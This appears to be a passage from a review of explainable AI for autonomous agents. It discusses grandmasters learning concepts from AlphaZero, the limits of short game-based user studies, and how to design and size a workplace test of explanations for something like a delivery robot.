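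### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experts might learn more from an agent than people who are new to it. Schut and colleagues (2025) tested whether chess grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its network for concepts that were uncommon in human games and kept those that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

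This is encouraging evidence that a program can teach people something beyond existing human knowledge. But the study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The players also had years of chess experience to help them work out why a move was good.

AlphaZero uses the rules of chess to search through future moves, so it is not model-free and can show the continuation that makes a move worthwhile. A model-free agent may output only the move, and people would have to find the continuation another way.

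### From games to real use

These studies are a poor guide to how much an explanation would help in a workplace. Many participants had just learned the game and spent a short time on the task. In the goal identification study, for example, the median time was about 14 minutes for the instructions and all 16 questions. A warehouse worker might work with the same robot for months, and these studies can't show whether the worker would be more likely to learn much more about it or to stop reading its explanations after a week.

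Accuracy varied greatly even between decisions in the same game, so a gain of ten percentage points in Pac-Man isn't good evidence of a similar gain for a delivery robot. The mismatch between how people rate explanations and how well they perform with them is more likely to hold in other settings, because it appeared with different agents, tasks and kinds of explanation. A company should therefore not choose an explanation tool just because its staff like it.

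There is also little evidence about correcting agents. Participants in these comparisons predicted actions, judged goals or chose between agents, but did not repair one. The study of the coffee-making agent came closer because participants had to find the cause of a failure, but a developer would also have to change the agent and check that the change worked.

A workplace test should include the situations in which people would need the explanation. For the delivery robot, that means asking staff what it will do when a door is closed or the floor has just been repaired, as well as which corridor it takes on an ordinary day. Such a test can require many people. If 60% of staff answer correctly without an explanation and 75% with one, and each person answers one question, a study needs about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance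 level. A company with fewer operators would have to ask each of them many questions, and would learn less about how other people would do.
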